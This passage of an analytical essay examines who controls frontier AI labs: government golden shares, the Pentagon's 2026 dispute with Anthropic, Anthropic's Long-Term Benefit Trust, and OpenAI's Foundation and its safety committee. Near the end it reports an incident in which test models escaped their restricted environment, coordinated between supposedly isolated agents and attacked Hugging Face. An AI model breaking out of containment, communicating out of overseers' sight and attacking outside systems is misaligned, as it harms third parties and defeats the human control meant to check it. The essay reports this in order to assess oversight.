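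A president who controls the state's golden share could use it to extract unrelated concessions. If the lab urgently needed consent for a merger, for example, the president could agree on condition that the lab lifts its limits on how the police use its models. The more decisions that require consent, the more often the president can do this. It would be harder if consent came from a commission whose members served fixed terms and had to decide by a deadline and give reasons. But a commission would also be slower, and would need members who can resist the president.

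The veto still has a democratic argument in its favor, since voters can replace a president but SpaceX's other shareholders can't replace Musk. However, elections are years apart, and a president who can direct very capable AI might use it to influence the next one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government put heavy pressure on a lab without owning any special share in it. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's models through partners since 2025 under a policy that included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

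On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

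Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, though some were given six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people should decide such things, not "unelected tech executives". In early March, his department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

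That complaint matters here because anyone who worries about one person controlling AI should also object to a chief executive running a war. But Anthropic's restrictions gave it less power than Hegseth described. They were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. Once the military had a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The department's claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" rested on a December 2025 meeting where, by the department's account, company leaders said officials would have to call for permission to make an exception to the two bans.

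Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one made under a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, denied it a fair process, and broken the statute. An email sent on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, counted against the government. In it, the official who had written the case for the designation discussed a contract with Anthropic's chief executive and said they were "very close here". Lin added that the department remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

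Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view when it upheld the other designation, by two votes to one, on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Limits that a company trains into a model could cause such a shutdown even if nobody at the company can access the model.

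Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. If the September decision stands, the Pentagon can keep a lab out of military supply chains for refusing to lift restrictions like Anthropic's.

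None of this pressure went through Anthropic's shareholders or board, and neither the founders nor the Trust had a vote that could prevent the designation. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. State officials can also constrain a lab without owning shares, as the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit do.

A golden share would have given the government another way to apply pressure. Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing during the dispute. If Trump had held a veto over the listing, he could have blocked it until the company dropped its two restrictions. Anthropic would probably have had a weaker case in court, because it would have agreed to the veto in advance.

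## Long-term benefit trusts and independent mission boards

A golden share usually lets its holder veto certain decisions, which have to be listed in advance. Anthropic's founders also worried about situations that nobody could list, so they gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. The Trust is an example of a mission guardian, a person or group with power inside a for-profit company to put a mission above investors' wishes.

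When Anthropic published the Trust's design in September 2023, it explained that company directors have several reasons to put shareholders first. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. A dangerous model might also hurt members of the public, who, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with the company. Anthropic expected directors' incentives to matter mostly in extreme cases, such as a choice between checking a model carefully for catastrophic risks and getting it to market first. It did not expect the Trust to get involved in everyday business.

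### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees cheat them. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which trustees serve a stated purpose instead. Its purpose, like the company's, is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Humanity cannot sue to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose, so someone else has to be able to. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as outside lawyers for Anthropic, explain that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The company and its big shareholders would probably object if the trustees interfered too much, but they would not have much reason to complain if the trustees did too little,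 for example by going along with whatever management wanted.

The trustees cannot ignore profit either. According to the lawyers, they must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines making money with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who thought the company should stop selling AI would have trouble reconciling that view with the agreement.

The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, with the narrow role of keeping the Trust under Delaware law. The voting trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if a decision halved its share price.

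Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, and Zinner reports that they must also give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, where Daniela Amodei has a seat. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

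The lawyers present the short terms as a way for trustees to keep reassessing one another, but the short terms also make it easy for a majority to take over. Any three of the five trustees can together decline to renew the other two when their terms end, then choose their replacements. The company can argue against the new trustees but cannot block them.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission but also raises questions about independence.

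### From the Class T share to a decision

The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created when it closed a funding round in 2023. The Trust originally held 1,000 of these shares. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic merged them into one on September 17, 2026, without changing their powers. The share pays nothing and does not expire.

The holder of the Class T share can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote normally decides the other three seats. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. This could matter a lot, because anyone who can hold up that appointment can limit the Trust to three of the seven directors.

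The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major steps. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. A separate agreement lets the trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

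Suppose Anthropic's management wants to sell a copy of its most capable model to another company. The trustees get notice, ask to see the contract and decide that the sale is reckless. They can tell management so, but they can't cancel the sale. They have to turn to the four directors they elected, who can stop it at a full board meeting if all four vote against it. If one sides with management, the sale goes ahead by four votes to three.

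The trustees could then replace that director by a majority vote, which takes three votes whether four or five trustees are in office. The new director would have to agree with the other three directors, and the board would have to order management to drop the deal. If the chief executive refused, the same four directors could replace him with someone who would obey. All this has to happen before the buyer has the model, since nobody can reliably take back a copied file.

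Some accounts of the Trust make its power sound more direct than it is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to block important company decisions. In its announcement of a new trustee, Anthropic wrote that the Trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both descriptions are fair if they mean that the trustees can work through the board. But Popular AI notes that, according to the stock market filing, neither the Trust nor its trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy.

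The trustees therefore have no veto over releasing a model, and the board may not have to vote on a release either. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on this. If the chief executive can release a model without asking the board, the Trust's directors have to find out about the plan in time and put it on the agenda themselves.

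### Slow to get a majority, quick to lose it

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a forerunner of the Trust called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. Under the 2023 design, the Trust would start with one of five board seats, then get two, and finally three. The later seats depended on dates and fundraising milestones, but Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic phased in the seats because it wanted time to fix mistakes in an experimental structure and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult.

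The trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board well before the deadline but did not use it until much later. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the last stage of the phase-in to November 2024.

| Date | What happened | Directors chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the design | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins the board | 1 |
| November 2024 | The phase-in ends, so the Trust can elect a majority | 1 |
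| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 |

The trustees first had a majority about 17 months after they gained the right to one, and they lost it within weeks. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7. loops assumes Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and thinks the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

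The delay may have had innocent causes. Few people have the experience and time to oversee a frontier lab and are also free of awkward ties to its rivals. But Anthropic designed the Trust for emergencies, so if the trustees had thought one was likely in 2025, they would have had a strong reason to fill the seats sooner.

Trustee seats have also gone unfilled. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and the next new trustee, Richard Fontaine, did not join until June 2025. For more than a year, there were three trustees instead of five, so any two of them formed a majority.

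Two more of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, have left. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, is the only trustee left from 2023. One seat was empty at the time of the listing. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026.

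The first trustees included Christiano, who had founded a research center on aligning AI with human intentions. Among the current trustees, Shah's background is in global health, Fontaine's in national security, Bernanke's in economics and Stubbs's in physics. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke and Stubbs may be harder to pressure than a little-known specialist, because neither needs the post. But they have to rely on others to tell them when a technical reassurance is wrong, and most of the people who could best do so are company employees.

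### The trustee who joined the company

Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining the Trust. He had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He soon left the Trust to become an executive at Anthropic.

Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee, and his experience in law and government would be useful to any AI company. But the people trustees are supposed to watch can also offer them senior jobs at Anthropic. Trustees who think such an offer is possible have a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody ever mentions it. These jobs can be worth a great deal, yet a trustee who owns no Anthropic stock counts as financially disinterested.

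Barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for, say, three years would reduce this problem. A job offer would be worth less to them, and management would find it harder to time one to its advantage. But some good candidates would turn down a one-year post that kept them from working for a large employer for three years afterward.

### What an empty seat was worth

When Kreps left, the board had six directors. The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held the other seats. According to loops, the charter at that time let a chief executive who was also a director break a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter.

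If the three Trust directors wanted to delay a model for more testing and the other three did not, Dario Amodei would break the tie against the delay. Had the Trust filled the seventh seat with someone who agreed with its other directors, the delay would have passed four to three. One resignation therefore shifted control of any vote that split the board this way from the Trust's directors to the chief executive's side.

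In a vote on dismissing Amodei himself, his conflict of interest would have prevented him from breaking the tie. He would still have kept his job, because a tied motion fails. The Trust's directors could have won only if he did not vote at all, or if his sister or Razavi voted against him.

This was partly the trustees' own doing, since filling the seat was up to them. But it shows how thin a majority of four out of seven is. It can be lost at any time if one of the four directors falls ill, resigns, has a conflict of interest or changes sides.

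Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed in November, and it is unclear whether that charter keeps the tie-break. Without a tie-break, a tied motion fails. This would help the Trust's directors when management needs the board's approval, for example to amend the charter, because three votes would be enough to refuse it. It would not help them when management can act unless the board stops it, which may well be the case for a model release.

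### Who can change or end the Trust

The designers had to decide what would happen if the Trust turned out to be a bad idea. A structure that anyone can easily undo gives no protection, but they did not expect to get an experiment right the first time. Morley and his coauthors describe three ways to make important changes under the 2023 terms:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board.
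- A large enough supermajority of shareholders agrees, whatever the trustees think.

The time limit on agreement between trustees and directors makes sense because, once the trustees choose most of the board, they would mostly be agreeing with their own appointees. Anthropic called the shareholder supermajority a "failsafe". The required share of votes rose as the Trust gained power, on the theory that mistakes would show up early and the stakes would be higher later.

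Anthropic did not give the percentages in its 2023 announcement. The Financial Times later reported a threshold of 85 percent. According to Longterm Wiki, one route under the older charter required 85 percent of the voting power and became available a year after the phase-in ended, and another involved 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock.

An 85 percent rule protects the trustees as long as holders of just over 15 percent of the votes support them. This is strong protection in an ordinary company with many shareholders, because a campaign to reach 85 percent has to win over nearly all the shareholders who usually vote and most of those who usually don't.

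The listing would have changed this calculation. If the same test applied to the new general vote, the founders' single share would supply 50.1 of the required 85 percentage points. Class A holds the other 49.9 points and would need to supply 34.9 of them, or about 70 percent of its votes. Without the founders, even a unanimous Class A would reach only 49.9.

The charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 had no shareholder override, according to loops. Its procedure for turning Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops infers that any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that the Trust appears to have signed, and that might restrict whom it can appoint, was not public either. Bilanz made the same complaint about undisclosed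 terms two weeks later.

The listing then brought a new class of stock for employees, Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan in September as a way to give staff tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI, writing after the filing, says Class E carries votes on "specified protections" and has no meaningful economic rights. Most importantly, Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

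| Source | Who can change the Trust without its consent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A supermajority of shareholders, rising over time |
| Longterm Wiki, on the older charter | Holders of 85% of the voting power, or a route involving 75% of the founders' voting common stock |
| loops, on the September 2026 charter | Nobody, under the charter itself |
| Mowshowitz, on the October 2026 filing | The founders and the employees, acting together |

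These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because they describe different documents at different times, but they suggest a change in who can override the Trust. In 2023, Anthropic described the power to do so as a protection for shareholders in general. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees and founders now have that power, but someone who buys its stock on Nasdaq does not.

### What the employees add

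No single founder can get rid of the Trust under this arrangement. Dario Amodei would need the support of three other founders to direct the Class F share, and then enough employees to win the employees' vote. That is a much larger group than the three trustees who can choose most of the board.

Employees are in some ways a good choice for this job. They know far more about the company's models than outside shareholders do, and many joined because of its mission. A founder who wanted to abolish the Trust to release a dangerous model would have to explain the plan to the people who had tested it, which would be hard to do quietly.

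Employees are also easy for management to reach. The chief executive can address the whole staff at any time, while trustees whom most employees have never met would have to make their case from outside. Employees with Anthropic stock would lose money if the trustees stopped a profitable release, and those who think a manager might learn how they voted have a reason to be careful. Staff with large stakes are among the "superstakeholders" that *Amoral Drift* warns about, and at OpenAI in 2023 they backed the chief executive against the board.

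The outcome would therefore depend largely on what the trustees had done to provoke the vote. They would probably lose if they had dismissed a popular chief executive without giving a reason, but they would have a better chance if they had published test results that alarmed the company's safety researchers. The Trust has a practical reason to build a reputation among the staff before any such vote.

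### Signs of influence

The clearest evidence that management listens to the trustees concerns Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The trustees advised on Anthropic's decision to make it available only to selected organizations. The decision was important and cost the company sales, at least at first.

It is harder to say whether the trustees' advice changed anything, because Anthropic's managers had their own reasons to be careful with Mythos, including the legal and political trouble that would follow if criminals used it. If management already favored a limited release and the trustees agreed, the result would have been the same without them.

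The Trust is not known to have clashed publicly with Anthropic's management, removed a director, or forced the company to reverse a decision. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether managers avoid clashes by taking the trustees' views into account before deciding, whether the trustees rarely disagree with management, or whether they disagree and give way.

Outsiders would learn more from a single public disagreement than from several more years of calm. They would also learn more from regular reports in which the trustees said what they had asked for, what the company had refused to give them and how they had voted, with commercial secrets removed. loops asks only that Anthropic publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, arguing that a company with this mission should let the public see who governs its models.

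### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had an independent mission board for much longer than Anthropic has had its trust, and the board has fought openly with the company's owner. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the sale agreement created the board to protect the social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The board's independent members chose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

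Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board coexisted for two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever wanted to keep doing business in Israel, and several American states began pulling their pension money out of Unilever over the decision. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which could keep selling in the West Bank. The board sued, failed to get an emergency order against the sale, and settled in December.

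Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of preventing it from speaking up for Palestinian refugees. Unilever spun off its ice cream business the following year as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025, the new parent introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which made the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue.

In a 2026 paper on mission guardians, Fried and Reiter use the Ben & Jerry's board as their case of failure and argue that investors need a way to remove guardians. The episode supports them in one respect, because people with no money in Unilever made a decision that cost its investors money. Unilever had no straightforward way to replace them and spent years in disputes over a small part of its business.

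Ben & Jerry's independent board had a right to protect the brand's values, but Unilever owned the assets and got around the board by selling some of them. A guardian with authority over only one subject is in a weak position if the owner controls everything else. Anthropic's Trust has the opposite kind of power, because it can choose most of the company's board but has no subject reserved for it. As long as the Trust's four directors voted together, they could block a sale like Unilever's, which would normally need the board's approval.

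### Whether investors should be able to remove a guardian

One reason to make mission guardians removable is that they don't bear the losses their mistakes cause. Suppose investors see a one-in-ten chance that a lab's trustees will someday make an error that destroys half the company's value. If nobody can remove the trustees, the stock is worth about 5 percent less to those investors. A lab selling $100 billion of shares would then raise about $5 billion less, and some of that money might have funded safety research.

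A lab also has its own reasons to want a way to override its trustees. They can fall under the control of a faction, lose interest or be wrong about what is safe. Because Anthropic's trustees choose one another, a bad majority could continue indefinitely if nobody outside the Trust could override it. Delaware courts might step in if the trustees broke the terms of the trust, but not merely because they had poor judgment.

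Critics of the Trust reply that it offers little protection if investors can remove it. Trustees must be able to say no when a lot of money is at stake, and that is when investors would use a removal power. Investors might not even have to use it. Trustees who expect to lose their positions, or the Trust itself, after blocking a release may accept a few extra tests instead, and the threat would have worked without leaving any public trace.

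Anthropic's listing gives some evidence on the first argument. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The public buyers could not remove the trustees on their own. So even without that power, investors will put very large sums into a lab, at least when its business is growing quickly. They may have demanded a lower price in return, but the amount raised can't show whether they did. They may also have been reassured that the founders and employees could overrule the Trust, since both groups own stock.

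This makes Fried and Reiter's argument look too strong if it means that a lab cannot raise money otherwise. It is more persuasive as a warning about power that nobody can take away. If three trustees had permanent control of a frontier lab, chose their own successors and were not paid for performance, the lab would have a version of the problem that Sutskever and Brockman described in 2017, with three people in control instead of one.

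The critics' argument depends on who can override the Trust. Under an 85 percent rule, investors who want more profit would need nearly every shareholder to agree, and holders of a little over 15 percent could block even the founders. If the founders and employees can override the Trust by themselves, outside shareholders can't stop them. The trustees are then well protected against a hedge fund but poorly protected against a popular chief executive with a loyal staff. That arrangement is sensible if the main worry is investors, but less so if it is the people running the lab.

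A delay could make the power to remove trustees less damaging. If an override took effect only six months after a public vote, the trustees' directors could keep a dangerous model off the market during that time and publish their reasons. Investors could still end a bad guardianship, but nobody could dismiss the trustees in order to release a model immediately. A rival might release a similar model before the six months were over, and the founders would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk.

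## Nonprofit and foundation parents

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the charity responsible for OpenAI's mission has a large financial stake in the company, owning about a quarter of it. A charity has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it, and anyone who wants to take over the company it controls has to persuade the charity's board. Danish foundations have controlled large companies in this way for more than a century.

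### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and put the nonprofit in control of it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed separating the two, with the company running the business and the nonprofit becoming an ordinary charity for health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

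The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation started with 26 percent of the company's stock, Microsoft with roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors with 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The whole holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing, making the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times).

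A 26 percent stake would not normally control a company. The Foundation's control comes from OpenAI's Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the holder has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
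- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create new stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Issuing new shares doesn't weaken these rights to appoint directors. If stock sales reduced the Foundation's stake in OpenAI to 5 percent, the Foundation would still choose every director. At Anthropic, the holder of the Class T share chooses four of the seven directors.

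The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock, much as the Reuters trustees waived their ownership limit for the Thomson family. The board has promised to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that weakens the stock. This gives the attorney general time to object or sue, but not the power to veto the decision.

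The Foundation has eleven directors, so if all of them attend, six can replace OpenAI Group's whole board. No single person can do it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, who has one vote.

### Who else can remove OpenAI's directors

The California agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but omits that word when describing the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI staff that had campaigned against the original plan, explains why in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025): OpenAI Group's charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

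The two-thirds vote needed to remove a director is hard to reach while the Foundation is a large shareholder. If the Foundation votes its 26 percent to keep a director, removal requires 66.7 of the remaining 74 percent, or about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes. If its stake fell to 20 percent, removal would require about 83 percent of their votes. Microsoft and the Foundation can together block any removal as long as they hold more than a third of the votes.

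OpenAI Group's board has nine members, so a successful campaign could remove three of them in a year, and the Foundation would appoint their replacements. The other shareholders can remove a director they think cares too much about the mission, but they cannot choose a successor who cares less. *Not For Private Gain* still describes the removal rule as a weakness, and the rule could become one if the Foundation sells stock to pay for its grants.

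### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Several of them concern control.

OpenAI Group must share the Foundation's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It must also publish and follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but pointed out that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

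On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose releasing a model a month early, before some tests are finished, would bring in $2 billion. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors could not count that money as a reason to go ahead.

A director who wants to release the model can still argue that doing so serves the mission of benefiting humanity, because a delay would keep a useful product from millions of people or because the revenue would pay for safety research. The rule also covers only safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not published its definition of those. Lobbying against an AI law might fall outside the definition, for example, though it could affect safety more than any single release.

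The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have less direct power because they have to work through the directors they elect. In September 2024, the committee's four members were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined in September 2026. If the other four are still members and the committee decides by majority, three people can stop a release.

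Three people may not be able to keep that power, however. The California agreement does not prevent the Foundation's board from replacing the committee's members, as long as the chair does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The board must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but not about changes to its membership.

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of management. The company's board decides for itself whether a director has a relationship that could affect their judgment. Another commitment limits the overlap between the company's board and the Foundation's. The chair of the safety committee may serve only on the Foundation's board, and a second Foundation director had to do the same within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists both conditions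 among the terms for letting the deal proceed.

### Why shared directors weaken the second board

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend its meetings as non-voting observers. OpenAI says the overlap is partly meant to avoid "fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board know far more about it than outsiders who get an occasional briefing. But when the Foundation reviews a decision by OpenAI Group's board, most of the reviewers have already voted on it.

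Suppose OpenAI Group's board approves a contract that Kolter and Christiano think conflicts with the mission. The Foundation could overrule the board by replacing its directors. The table assumes that everyone attends and that each director who sits on both boards votes the same way on both.

| OpenAI Group's board, for and against | Foundation's board, for and against | Can the Foundation overrule? |
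|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 5–6 | Yes |
| 6–3 | 6–5 | No |
| 7–2 | 7–4 | No |
| 9–0 | 9–2 | No |

The Foundation board can reverse a company board decision only if it was decided by a single vote. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation board couldn't reverse even those decisions, because Kolter's vote would have turned a 5–4 decision into a 5–5 tie. A Foundation board that shared no directors with the company board could overrule it even when it was unanimous.

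Directors might vote differently in their two roles, since a contract can be good for investors and bad for the mission. The attorneys general are relying on them to do so, and require shared directors to take annual training on the duties of each seat. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. But a director who had just approved a contract at one meeting would have to vote at the next to replace people for approving it, possibly including themselves.

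If the shared directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Class N stock could have almost the opposite of its intended effect. Not For Private Gain argues that it would mostly strengthen the sitting directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special votes for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, though OpenAI's previous board did dismiss him in 2023.

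The Foundation has another conflict because almost all its wealth is OpenAI stock and a warrant for more. If halting a release reduced the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the shares it held at the end of 2025, money it could otherwise have spent on curing diseases. Even a director with no personal stake in OpenAI might sincerely consider that a reason to allow the release. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant rewards rapid growth and could bias the safety committee towards speed.

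### How the terms worked in the first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

Kolter says the committee has delayed models, which is more than Anthropic's trustees are publicly known to have done. He doesn't say which models it delayed or for how long. The committee is older than the restructuring, so some of the delays may have come before it. The lack of pushback might mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it asked for delays they could easily live with.

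The hardest test so far began before any release, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later.

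The power to halt releases doesn't help much if a model does damage during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened if it had known enough. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said the committee would oversee the investigation. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The version then in force dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

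Not For Private Gain went through the commitments one by one. These are its verdicts on the ones most relevant to control.

| Commitment | Verdict in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps control through Class N stock | Compliant |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
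| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined |

The verdict on safety decisions is the weakest. It relies heavily on the Hugging Face attack, which shows that OpenAI made serious mistakes, but not that its directors put investors' returns ahead of the mission. The directors may not have made the relevant decisions.

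The complaint about resources is better supported. The review found no public sign that anyone works full time to help the committee oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive of its own. The committee's members are part-time directors. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check the company's work.

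Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. But in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the chief executives of two OpenAI customers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. A customer's chief executive doesn't take orders from Altman and may be a demanding critic of the product, but might also want OpenAI's best models as soon as possible.

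### The director who joined in September

OpenAI filled the second Foundation-only seat soon after the review, about six weeks before the deadline. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, would join its board and the safety committee. He also advises the federal center that evaluates frontier models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

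Christiano has more relevant expertise than most directors and has publicly taken a position that OpenAI might find awkward. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

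Christiano's appointment did less to separate the boards than OpenAI had suggested it would. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also served on the company's board. OpenAI said that one more would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which would have left six shared directors out of eight, or 75 percent. Instead, it added two shared directors and one Foundation-only director, so nine of the eleven, or 82 percent, are now shared. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum. The California agreement refers to "at least one current" Foundation director, which could strictly mean someone already on the board in 2025, but the report card accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

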